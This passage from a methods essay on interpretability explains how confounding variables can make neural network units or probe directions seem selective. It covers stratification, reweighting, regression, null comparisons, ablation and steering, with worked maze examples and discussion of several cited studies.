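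where q(z) is the weight of stratum z and the weights add up to 1. For the location unit in the maze example, which outputs 1.0 for the upper half and 0.2 for the lower half, D is zero for any choice of weights.

### Reweighting and effective sample size

Reweighting gives the same answer by another route. Instead of averaging differences, the researcher weights the inputs so that both conditions have the same mix of strata. An input in stratum z gets the weight q(z)/p(z), where p(z) is the stratum's actual share of that condition. To bring both conditions to 55% upper, halfway between the 80% in A and the 30% in B, the weights are:

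| Goal | Weight in A | Weight in B |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half | 0.55 / 0.80 = 0.6875 | 0.55 / 0.30 = 1.833 |
| Lower half | 0.45 / 0.20 = 2.25 | 0.45 / 0.70 = 0.643 |

The weighted average is then 0.55 × 1.0 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.64 in both conditions, and the false gap of 0.40 is gone. The researcher can use the same weights to draw histograms, compute an AUC or train a probe.

Unequal weights make an average noisier. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted inputs that would give the same standard error, assuming equally noisy activations in every stratum:

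n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

With 1,000 mazes per condition, A has an effective size of 1,000² / (800 × 0.6875² + 200 × 2.25²), or about 719, and B has one of about 771. Reweighting keeps more of the data than subsampling, which left 500 mazes per condition, 60% of them upper. Reweighting to that same mix gives effective sizes of 800 for A and 700 for B.

For weights of this kind, the formula can also be written as

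n_eff = n / Σ [q(z)² / p(z)],

which shows how the method breaks down. As p(z) approaches zero, the sum grows without limit. If the goal were in the upper half in 99% of the A mazes, the ten remaining mazes would each have a weight of 45, and the effective size would be 49. At 99.9%, a single maze would carry 45% of the total weight and the effective size would be about 5. Even that figure would be too optimistic, since one maze can't show how much activations vary in the lower half. Researchers should therefore report the largest weight along with the effective size. Capping the largest weights reduces the noise but brings back part of the imbalance.

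Ten nuisance variables with two values each give 1,024 strata, many of which will be nearly empty. The usual alternative is to fit a model that estimates the probability e that an input with given properties comes from condition A. The researcher then weights A inputs by 1/e and B inputs by 1/(1 − e). In the maze example, 800 of the 1,100 upper-half mazes are from A, so e is 0.727 there and the weight is 1.375. All four weights are twice those in the table, so the weighted averages are identical. With many variables, the result depends on how well the model estimates e. The researcher can check this by tabulating every nuisance variable again with the weights applied.

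### Regression on the nuisance variable

Regression estimates the responses to the condition and the nuisance variable together:

activation = a + b × condition + g × location + noise.

Here the condition is 1 in A and 0 in B, and the location is 1 for the upper half and 0 for the lower half. For the location unit, the best fit is a = 0.2, b = 0 and g = 0.8, so the regression correctly finds no response to the condition.

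If the regression has a separate term for each stratum, b is a stratified difference with weights proportional to n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of inputs from each condition in the stratum. In the original example, the upper half gets 58% of the weight. If 99% of the A mazes had the goal in the upper half, that half would get 96%, and b would almost entirely reflect the unit's behaviour there. Standard regression output doesn't include these weights.

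Some researchers first regress the activations on the nuisance variable alone and then compare the residuals, but this removes part of any real response. Suppose a unit outputs 1 in A and 0 in B, wherever the goal is. The goal is in the upper half in 80% of A mazes and 30% of B mazes, so the first regression gives location a coefficient of 0.505. The gap between A and B in the residuals is then 1 − 0.505 × (0.8 − 0.3), or about 0.75, so a quarter of the true response is lost. Fitting both terms at once avoids this, as in the joint models of position and direction.

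A straight-line fit can also miss the confound. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when the goal is 6 squares away and 0 when it is 2 or 10 squares away. In condition A, 25% of the goals are at 2 squares, 50% at 6 and 25% at 10. In condition B, the shares are 40%, 20% and 40%. The average distance is 6 in both conditions and the fitted slope is zero, so the regression attributes the whole gap of 0.3 to the condition. Entering each distance as a separate category brings b to zero. For a variable with many values, a flexible curve has nearly the same effect.

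Regression also gives an estimate when the data can't support one. Suppose a unit's activation rises by 0.1 with each row of the goal's height up to row 5, then stays at 0.5. If the goals in B are spread evenly over rows 1 to 5 and those in A over rows 6 to 10, the conditions have no height in common. The regression extends a line across the gap and gives an estimated response of −0.05, although the unit doesn't respond to the condition. A table of heights by condition would have shown that no comparison was possible.

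Errors in the recorded nuisance variable can leave much of a false gap in place after adjustment. Suppose the goal's half is recorded wrongly in a random 10% of mazes. Each recorded stratum then contains different proportions of misclassified A and B mazes. Among mazes recorded as lower half, the goal is actually in the upper half in 31% of the A mazes but only 5% of the B mazes. Regression on the recorded half leaves a false gap of about 0.17, more than 40% of the original, and stratifying or reweighting by the same record does no better. Token positions and prompt lengths are exact, so this problem mostly concerns variables such as difficulty, topic or style, which researchers often take from another model's ratings. A small remaining effect after adjusting for such a variable is weak evidence of selectivity.

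### Conditional information in hippocampal recordings

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, whatever the shape of the relation. It is zero only if the two are independent. Conditional mutual information is its average within strata:

I(activation; condition | z) = Σ p(z) I(activation; condition within stratum z).

In the maze example, with equal numbers of A and B mazes, the location unit's activation carries about 0.19 bits of information about the condition. If the half of the maze is already known, the activation adds no information about the condition.

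In *INTENSE*, Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) used this measure as part of a larger procedure to determine what neurons in the mouse hippocampus respond to. They recorded 16 mice exploring a square box with four objects, in 64 sessions of about ten minutes each. They measured calcium fluorescence, which rises when a neuron fires and fades slowly, and tested every neuron against 17 variables, including position, speed, head direction, rearing and contact with each object.

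To set a threshold, they shifted the behaviour in time relative to the fluorescence, moving the end of the behavioural recording to its start. This preserves the slow changes in both. In simulations where 5% of the pairs of signal and variable were truly related, only 6% to 13% of the detections were correct when tests treated every time point as independent.

In the mouse recordings, 25.8% of neurons were selective for at least one variable, and 19.0% of those appeared selective for two or more. Many of these variables overlap, since a freezing mouse is also at rest and a running mouse is also moving fast. Correcting for this overlap reduced the number of neurons selective for two or more variables from 1,480 to 868, so Pospelov and colleagues attribute 41.4% of the apparent mixed selectivity to correlations in behaviour.

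Most of that reduction came from fixed rules for variables that nearly duplicate each other, which the procedure applied before it tested conditional mutual information. For example, if a neuron seemed selective for both running and speed, the rules credited running. A separate rule merged position with a zone of the box, such as a corner, if the neuron's preferred place lay inside that zone, and otherwise kept only position. Only 260 pairs of related variables reached the conditional test, and both selectivities survived in 92.7% of them. The 41.4% therefore depends heavily on which variables the researchers decided to treat as duplicates. That decision is reasonable for freezing and rest, but some researchers would want to use the data, not a fixed rule, to choose between running and speed.

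After correction, 11.2% of the selective neurons still had two or more selectivities. The researchers estimated how many of these could be errors by using the recorded behaviour to simulate neurons with one true selectivity. The procedure wrongly left 4.5% of the simulated neurons with two or more. Some mixed selectivity is therefore probably real, but up to two fifths of the remaining cases could be errors.

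The conditional test also controls for only one other variable at a time. A neuron that responds to a combination of speed and position could appear selective for a third variable that depends on both. The test cannot separate a response to an object from a response to its location if the object never moves. Pospelov and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that confounds can remain when behaviour is unmeasured or poorly measured.

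They prefer mutual information to regression because regression requires assuming a shape for the response. For example, directions of 359° and 1° are neighbours but lie at opposite ends of the scale. For head and body direction, linear correlation with the raw variable detected only 30% of the dependencies that mutual information found. A regression on the sine and cosine of the angle would avoid that failure.

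### Null comparisons and the explanations they test

A null comparison repeats the analysis on data that can't contain the supposed effect. The explanations it can rule out depend on which properties of the original data the researcher keeps intact.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled within strata | The recorded nuisance variable produces the gap | Unrecorded variables and differences inside coarse strata |
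| Random categories matched for frequency and length | Any set of similar words would score as high | Other properties that the category's words share |
| Control task with random labels | The probe memorises a label for each word | Confounds that predict the real labels |
| Held-out groups | The probe recognises close relatives of its training items | Confounds present in every group |
| Untrained network | The inputs and the network's structure produce the score without training | Confounds that the network learned to detect |

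Shuffling labels within strata can reveal a confound that shuffling over the whole dataset misses. With 1,000 mazes per condition, shuffling the A and B labels over all mazes gives gaps with a standard deviation of about 0.018, so the location unit's gap of 0.40 looks highly significant. Shuffling the labels separately within the upper and lower halves gives a gap of exactly 0.40 every time, so the measured gap is no longer unusual. The within-position control for chain-of-thought states is an example of this method.

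Comparing the measured gap with the shuffled gaps tests for a real response but underestimates its size. If the unit also responds 0.1 more strongly in A, the measured gap is 0.50 and the shuffled gaps average about 0.425. The excess is only 0.075 because the shuffled data still contain the real response, spread over both conditions. The stratified difference D gives the correct 0.1.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026) combined several of these controls in *Learning to Read Out*. They examined the output matrix of Pythia-160M, a small language model, at different points in its training. The matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and they trained probes to recognise 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals, from these rows. The rows are weights, not activations, but the controls work the same way for both. The probes' median balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on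 tokens inside the category and the accuracy on tokens outside it, rose from 0.499 before the model's training to 0.874 at the end.

Common words may have distinctive rows simply because they are common. The researchers therefore replaced each category with random tokens of similar frequency, length, row size and type. As a second null, they shuffled the category labels among tokens that were similar in these respects. Of the 35 categories, 33 scored above the 95th percentile of both nulls by training step 512, and all did by step 1,000. With only 20 random versions of each null per category, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is weak evidence when 35 categories are tested.

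A matched random set can also mix nouns, verbs and names, so a probe that detected nouns in general could score higher on the animal category than on the random set. Drawing the random sets from nouns only would be a stricter test. A researcher with a candidate "animal" neuron could run the same test by computing the neuron's Cohen's d for 1,000 random sets of nouns with the same frequencies and lengths as the animal words.

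Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check whether a probe has learned a label for each word instead of reading a property from the activations. The researcher gives every word a random label, trains the same kind of probe on those labels, and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. Hewitt and Liang called the difference "selectivity", in a different sense from the one used for units. If a large probe reaches 97% on the real labels and 92% on random ones, the difference is only 5 points, and memorisation could explain most of its success. A smaller probe that reached 95% and 70% would be more convincing. But random labels have no systematic relation to frequency, length or position, so a probe that relies on one of these confounds can still show a large difference.

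Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, note that other researchers have questioned the validity of control tasks, and argue that a suitable data split makes them unnecessary. They trained linear probes to read how many times a letter occurs in a word, and kept the training and test words separate so that memorising words wouldn't help. This guards well against memorisation, but it doesn't remove confounds. Longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, so a probe that detected length could beat chance on new words. Different words can also share tokens, so a probe could learn to associate a final "ness" with at least two s's.

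The choice of what to hold out can change the result. In the first analysis by He and colleagues, 37% of the test tokens belonging to a category had a variant in the training data, such as "Dog" for "dog". When the researchers kept all variants of a word on the same side of the split, the final median accuracy fell from 0.874 to 0.841. One category, nouns for relations, fell to 0.500. Its 24 tokens came from only 14 words, and its earlier score had depended on recognising variants. Scores for the other categories mostly held up, although the researchers did not recompute the random baselines for the new split.

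Some probes are accurate even on activations from an untrained network. He and colleagues also tested activations from the larger Pythia-6.9B on sentences in which one person gives something to another. A probe had to determine whether the recipient was the first or second person named. It was 92.8% accurate before the model had been trained, so high accuracy early in training is weak evidence of what the model has learned. For subject-verb agreement, where the probe had to tell singular from plural subjects, accuracy rose from near chance to almost perfect by step 512, and that increase must come from training.

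### Number neurons in an untrained network

Comparisons with untrained networks were central to a dispute about whether networks develop a sense of number. Nasr and colleagues trained a network to classify objects in photographs, then showed it images of 1 to 30 dots. They used three sets of images so that the number of dots would not always vary with the same visual properties. One set had dots of random size and spacing, another kept total area and density constant, and the third used different shapes within an outline of constant area.

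A unit counted as number-selective if an analysis of variance showed a significant effect of number (p < 0.01), but no significant effect of the image set and no interaction between the two. Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6%) qualified. Their average responses peaked at a preferred number and fell on either side, much like those of neurons in a monkey's prefrontal cortex.

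Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, ran the same test on the same network with random weights. They found that 12.8% of units were number-selective, more than in the trained network, and that the units' response curves also resembled those of monkey neurons. The effect therefore doesn't require training on photographs, and the similarity to brain recordings can't show that training produced the effect.

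Zhang and Wu also increased the number of images from the original seven for each combination of number and image set. With 20, the share of number-selective units in the trained network fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. The share in the untrained network also dropped sharply. They concluded that the original finding resulted from using too few images.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. If the assumptions of the analysis roughly hold, about 1% of units that don't respond to number will pass a test at p < 0.01, however many images the researcher uses, so chance alone would not produce 9.6%. The fall more likely comes from the other half of the rule, under which a non-significant effect of the image set counts as proof that the image set doesn't matter. With more images, the test can detect smaller effects of the image set, so more units fail.

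Suppose one image set raises a unit's average activation by 0.15 standard deviations. The analysis would detect this in about 7% of cases with seven images per combination, 26% with 20 and 93% with 80. A unit that responds strongly to number and slightly to the image set would therefore usually qualify with seven images per combination but rarely with 80, even though its behaviour would be the same.

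The units that passed the original test may thus respond to number, or to a visual property that varies with number and that the three image sets don't fully separate from it. A better rule would require a large effect of number and evidence that the effect of the image set is below some limit, such as 0.1 standard deviations. More images would then make the classification more reliable instead of eliminating nearly every unit.

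Results from a network trained to count fit this reading. In that network, 68.4% of units were number-selective, and about 60% remained so when the test used 100 images per combination. But when the dots varied 50% more in size than in training, the network's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2%. The units' selectivity on familiar images therefore did not show that the network could ignore size in general.

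### Putting the control variable through the same analysis

Researchers often check for a confound with a simpler test than the one they used for the main result. For instance, they may train a probe on activations but compare average prompt lengths with a t-test. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2018) shows that this can miss a confound, and recommends running the full analysis on every control variable.

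Their example is a brain-imaging experiment with four runs. Each run has one trial of condition A and one of condition B, and A comes first in half of the runs. The measurement depends only on trial order. It is 10 in the first trial of each run and 20 in the second.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Condition B | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

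The averages are equal, so a t-test finds no difference and the balanced design appears to have worked. Suppose the researcher then trains a classifier on three runs and tests it on the fourth. With run 1 left out, A averages 16.7 in the training data and B averages 13.3, so the classifier learns that higher values mean A. But in run 1, A is 10 and B is 20, so it gets both wrong. The same happens whichever run is left out, so the accuracy is 0%.

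The classifier picks up the confound, but it is wrong every time because removing a run leaves the opposite order more common in the training data. In less extreme data, this bias could cancel a real effect and leave accuracy near 50%.

A t-test on reaction times would not detect the problem. If reaction times are 100 milliseconds in every first trial and 200 in every second, the conditions' averages are equal too. But the same classification run on these reaction times also gives 0% accuracy, which points to trial order as the cause. A researcher can find the problem before collecting any data by classifying the trial numbers instead of measurements. Görgen and colleagues also recommend running the analysis on the condition labels, which should give 100%, and on random numbers, which should average 50%.

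Researchers can also use the method to check a proposed remedy. If the researcher chooses the order at random in each run, the average accuracy over many experiments is 50%. But any single four-run experiment gives 0%, 75% or 100%, with probabilities of 3/8, 1/2 and 1/8. Testing on two runs at a time, one with each order, gives exactly 50% in every experiment.

Probes on language models can fail in the same way. Suppose a researcher uses two prompt templates and swaps them between the conditions in half of the topics. The templates are balanced overall, but leaving out one topic at a time unbalances the training data, just as leaving out one run does. Holding out topics in pairs with opposite assignments keeps the training data balanced.

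The second example uses real recordings from 17 people who pressed a button 12 times per run with the left hand and 3 times with the right. The analysis produced false positives even though it averaged the trials for each hand within a run before classifying them, which seemed to deal with the unequal numbers. It found information about which hand was used across much of the brain within two seconds of the press, before the blood-flow signal could have responded. When Görgen and colleagues ran 10,000 sets of random numbers through the analysis, 33% gave a significant result instead of the expected 5%.

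The cause was a difference in spread. An average of 3 trials has twice the standard deviation of an average of 12, and this can let a linear classifier score above chance even if the true means are equal. Suppose the standard deviations are 1 and 2 and the classifier's boundary lies 1.4 above the common mean. About 92% of the narrower class lies below the boundary and 24% of the wider class lies above it, so the accuracy is 58%. The common mean tends to fall on the narrower class's side of the boundary, as it does here, because the wider class's average in the training data is usually further from the true mean. With equal numbers of trials for each hand, the false positives fell to 5.4%.

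Averaging activations over texts of different lengths could have the same effect, since averages over longer texts usually vary less. A t-test on the average activations would not detect the problem, but averaging random numbers over the real text lengths and passing the results to the probe would.

For a single unit, the check takes a few lines of code. In the maze example, the researcher replaces each activation with 1 if the goal is in the upper half and 0 if it is in the lower half, then computes the same score. Cohen's d is 1.16, the same as for the unit, so the location of the goal is enough to explain the unit's score.

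## What ablation and steering can and cannot show about selectivity

Even after these controls, only an intervention can show that the network uses a unit. A change in behaviour does not prove that researchers have labelled the unit correctly, though they often treat it as proof. If the unit tracks a confound that the network relies on, intervening on the unit will also change behaviour.

### Removing and increasing an activation

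Ablation removes a unit's contribution. For a single neuron, the researcher usually sets the activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. For a direction w of length 1, the researcher subtracts the part of the layer's activations h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · w) w.

Steering adds activation along the direction instead. Because activations are larger in some models than in others, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, set the size of the addition as a fraction c of the length of h:

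h′ = h + c‖h‖ w.

Adding a "Paris" direction to Llama-3.1-8B at a steering strength of c = 0.2 put a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower into a neutral story. At c = 0.35, the model mostly repeated "Parisian". Strong enough steering can therefore change behaviour simply by disrupting the model.

To exclude such cases, Wu and colleagues required the Paris direction to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, the Tokyo direction to do the opposite, and random directions to do neither. Across five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, 71% to 100% of the 24 concepts passed.

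A direction can pass these tests and still have the wrong label. Wu and colleagues built their directions from sentences that often name the concept, and measured the effect on words such as "Paris" and "Eiffel", so a direction that represented only this vocabulary would pass. They suggest using sentences that don't name the concept, which would better test whether the model represents the city.

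### When a correlated feature changes behaviour

Suppose a feature responds only to the word "wait". Increasing its activation may make a language model write "wait" and then go back and correct a mistake. If this raises the model's accuracy on mathematics problems, a researcher might conclude that the feature represents reasoning, even though it represents a word that tends to come before a correction.

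In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed that a direction can perform well without tracking its supposed concept. They studied concept activation vectors, the directions that linear probes learn from images with and without a concept such as "horse". For each of 148 concepts, they trained a probe on activations from the image classifier ResNet50, using 50 images with the concept and 50 without.

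They then collected images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing the concept, and trained a new probe to separate 50 of these from other images without the concept. The training data for this "misaligned" probe contained no horses, yet on average the probe identified the real concept with 74% accuracy. The standard probes reached 81%, and chance was 50%, so correlated features were enough for about three quarters of the standard probes' advantage over chance.

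The two vectors had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the standard vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Some of this similarity is expected, because the misaligned probe was trained on images that the standard probe misclassified. In a separate test that supports the same conclusion, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, and the standard probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%. The altered images may look unnatural, which could account for part of the drop.

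Another test checked whether a small step along a "dog" vector makes ResNet50 more confident that an image shows a particular breed of dog. The step raised confidence in the breed about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most other classes. This is evidence that the vector has something to do with dogs, but a misaligned vector might pass too. Its cosine with the standard vector is 0.62, so a step along it also moves the activations 0.62 of that distance along the standard vector. Anyone who uses this test to support a label should also run it on the misaligned vector as a control.

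### Contrast localizers

Contrast localizers come from brain imaging. Researchers find the regions for a mental ability by comparing activity during a task that needs the ability with activity during a similar task that doesn't. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters.

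One localizer, for theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe or want), compared ten stories about a person with a false belief to ten about an outdated photograph. The other, for mathematical reasoning, compared 100 sums using numbers from 100 to 200 to 100 sums using numbers from 1 to 20. The researchers averaged each unit's activation over the tokens of each prompt, then computed a t-statistic, which is the difference between the unit's average activations on the two sets of prompts divided by the standard error of that difference. They zeroed the 1% of units with the highest t and measured accuracy on three theory-of-mind benchmarks and three mathematical ones.

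As controls, they ablated the 1% of units with the lowest t and, in 15 repetitions, a random 1%. Removing the top units did not reduce accuracy significantly more than the controls did on any benchmark. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, removing the bottom units reduced accuracy significantly more than removing the top or random ones. Removing the top units for mathematics also reduced accuracy on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than removing the top units for theory of mind did.

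These results are good evidence that this procedure does not isolate units specific to one ability, and confounds in the stimuli may be part of the reason. Only the false-belief stories involve people, so a unit that responds to people could rank near the top. A unit that responds to three-digit numbers could also rank near the top, since only the hard sums contain them.

The results don't show that the models lack specialised units. Jamaa and colleagues describe the bottom units as the least active, but the units with the lowest t-values are those that respond more to the control stimuli. These could include a unit that is very active on easy sums, and removing it could well harm the model's performance in mathematics. The tests on the image benchmarks also had little statistical power. With five models, a paired t-test reaches the 5% threshold only if the average difference is at least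 1.24 times the standard deviation of the differences between models.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) improved on this design in *On Emergent Social World Models*. They asked whether language models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. They had GPT-5 write 100 new stimuli per condition. In one set, the target and control prompts contain the same story about an economic game, but the target question is about what a player believes and the control question is about how much money the player will have. People appear in both prompts, so a unit that responds only to people would not separate them.

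Researchers ran eight localizers on 20 models and ablated at most the top 1% of units each time. As controls, they used the same number of units with t-values closest to zero, which avoids the problem with the bottom units. The table gives the average effects, which are normally in log odds for a beta regression.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind: intact model vs selected units removed | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
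| Theory of mind: control units vs selected units removed | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Pragmatics: intact model vs selected units removed | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Pragmatics: control units vs selected units removed | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |

Removing unselective units therefore also causes about three quarters of the damage. For a model with 60% accuracy, 0.25 corresponds to a drop of about 6 percentage points and 0.06 to about 1.5.

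The small remaining effect supports some sharing between the two abilities, but it doesn't clearly justify the label "theory of mind". Three of the eight localizers produced most of the effect. The drop in pragmatics was not reliably larger than the drop on general language tests. Removing the selected units also harmed entity tracking, which means keeping track of objects and their properties through a text, about as much as it harmed the two social abilities. In a false-belief story, the reader must remember where the keys are as well as what Tom believes, so these units may track objects. Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities may share such general mechanisms.

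### Why a null effect does not refute the label

If several units carry the same information, removing one may change nothing. Suppose a layer stores the same value twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). A new probe can still read y perfectly from the second copy, which the network may have been using all along.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested whether deleting a probe's direction removes the information from small networks trained on three tasks, including parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd) and the depth of nested brackets. After deleting the direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the remaining activations. In 58 of 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. Yet in the bracket task, the deletion reduced the networks' own accuracy by close to a third. A large ablation effect therefore doesn't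 show that the information is gone, because later layers may depend on the particular direction deleted.

Jiang then repeated the deletion, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe could beat chance or 100 of the layer's 128 directions were gone. In a Mamba-2 network trained on parity, this procedure deleted an average of 66 directions and removed 97% of the network's advantage over chance. Deleting the same number of random directions had no effect. Deleting a single direction had removed at most 4.9% of the advantage for any network on this task, which alone would have suggested that the network hardly needed the information.

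Repeated deletion is a much better test of necessity, but it is often incomplete. In an LSTM, a new probe could still decode parity with 86% accuracy after 100 deletions, though the network had lost almost all its advantage. By Jiang's argument, that loss can't establish that the network needed the information. Repeated deletion doesn't remove a confound either. If "wait" predicts reasoning in the dataset, the procedure will also delete directions that represent "wait", and losing those may cause the damage.

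Redundancy also complicated earlier work on image classifiers. Leavitt and Morcos describe conflicting results from studies that removed class-selective units. Instead of ablating units, they added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises the average class selectivity index. In a network trained on the image set CIFAR-10, they reduced the index by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, while reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly 2%. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

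Classifiers therefore don't need highly class-selective units. But a network trained to avoid them is a different network, so the experiment can't show whether an ordinary classifier uses the selective units it has.

### Language neurons under two rankings

An ablation's result also depends on how the researcher picks the units. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models. They ranked neurons by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much each neuron affects the model's prediction error. They then removed the top neurons for one language and measured the error on held-out sentences in both languages.

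Removing the "Chinese" neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing the "English" neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. In nine of the models, the researchers also tried ranking neurons by the difference in activation between the languages, and the effect was then significant in seven models for Chinese and seven for English. By these counts the asymmetry disappeared, though the researchers describe it as reversed. There were only 12 test sentences per language, so some results could easily fall on either side of the significance threshold.

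Ranking neurons by difference in activation measures selectivity, while ranking them by gradient favours neurons that already seem to affect the error. If neurons are chosen by gradient, a large effect after ablation is partly a result of that choice, even on new sentences, and does not independently confirm that the neurons are selective.

Performance on Chinese may also be easier to damage. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the "Chinese" neurons raised error by 8.8 more on Chinese than on English, while removing the "English" neurons raised error by 4.2 less on English than on Chinese. If both sets are equally selective, by s, and any ablation harms Chinese more by f, then s + f = 8.8 and s − f = −4.2. This gives s = 2.3 and f = 6.5, so most of the 8.8 would come from Chinese being easier to damage. Adding the two effects cancels f and leaves 2s. This sum was significantly positive in all 17 models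 under the gradient ranking, which supports some language-specific organisation but not the claim that it exists mainly for Chinese.

### Averaging effects over a mixed dataset

Researchers usually report an intervention's effect as the average change in the result across inputs. This average depends on the mix of inputs, just as a condition average does.

Suppose that removing the location unit from the maze example lowers the agent's success rate by 30 percentage points in mazes with the goal in the upper half, and doesn't change it in the others. The goal is in the upper half in 80% of the A mazes and 30% of the B mazes, so success falls by 24 points in A and 9 in B. This 15-point difference comes entirely from how often the goal is in the upper half, because the loss within each half is the same in both conditions. It is therefore not evidence that the agent needs the unit more when the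 goal is near.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a case where the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. One SAE feature seemed important over the whole dataset, but its activations showed that it was involved only when the repeated name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". If removing a feature lowers a score by 2 for one word order and by 0 for the other, a balanced dataset gives an average drop of 1, which is not the effect for either word order.

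The same note reports that steering smoothly increased the average probability of the chosen answer on questions about gun rights, but the probability fell in a considerable share of the individual examples. Effects can also cancel out in an average. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study in which removing class-selective units lowered accuracy for particular classes, but gains in other classes often left overall accuracy unchanged.

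The note recommends reporting the variance of the effects along with their average. The variance helps reveal a mixture but doesn't identify its cause. Measuring the effect separately in each stratum of a suspected confound is more informative. The comparison between conditions should then use the same stratum weights for both. Researchers should choose the strata before seeing the effects, because someone who tries enough splits will eventually find one that seems to explain them.

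### Matching the ablated units

A control set can match the selected units in number and still be too weak. If 1,000 selected units have typical activations of 2 and 1,000 control units have typical activations of 0.5, setting the selected units to zero moves the layer's activation vector a distance of about 63, while setting the controls to zero moves it about 16. If removing the selected units does more damage, the larger disturbance alone might explain it. The units that Tsvilodub and colleagues chose also clustered in certain layers, and damage to one layer may matter more than damage to another.

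Each selected unit should have a control unit from the same layer with a similar average activation and spread, but no response to the condition within strata. Jiang made a related comparison for directions. Removing random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's reduced the networks' advantage over chance by at most 0.4%, so the amount of variance removed did not explain the larger drops from removing the probe direction.

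The researcher also needs many control sets, since 15 random sets can't give a p-value below 1/16, or about 0.06.

Matched controls show whether the selected units matter more than similar ones, but not why. To find out why, the researcher can compare the selected units with units that respond equally strongly to the suspected confound but not to the condition. If removing either set has the same effect in every stratum, the confound is enough to explain the damage.

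What replaces the activation matters too. For the location unit, with equal numbers of A and B mazes, three choices give the following changes.

| Replacement | Change, goal in upper half | Change, goal in lower half |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Average over all mazes (0.64) | −0.36 | +0.44 |
| Average over mazes with the goal in the same half | 0 | 0 |

The last replacement keeps the unit's information about location and removes everything else. If the damage disappears with this replacement, the network was relying on the information about location. If damage remains, the network also uses something else the unit carries, which could be the condition or another variable that differs within each half. Swapping the unit's activation between the two mazes of a minimal pair, as researchers did with chess squares, tests the condition more directly.
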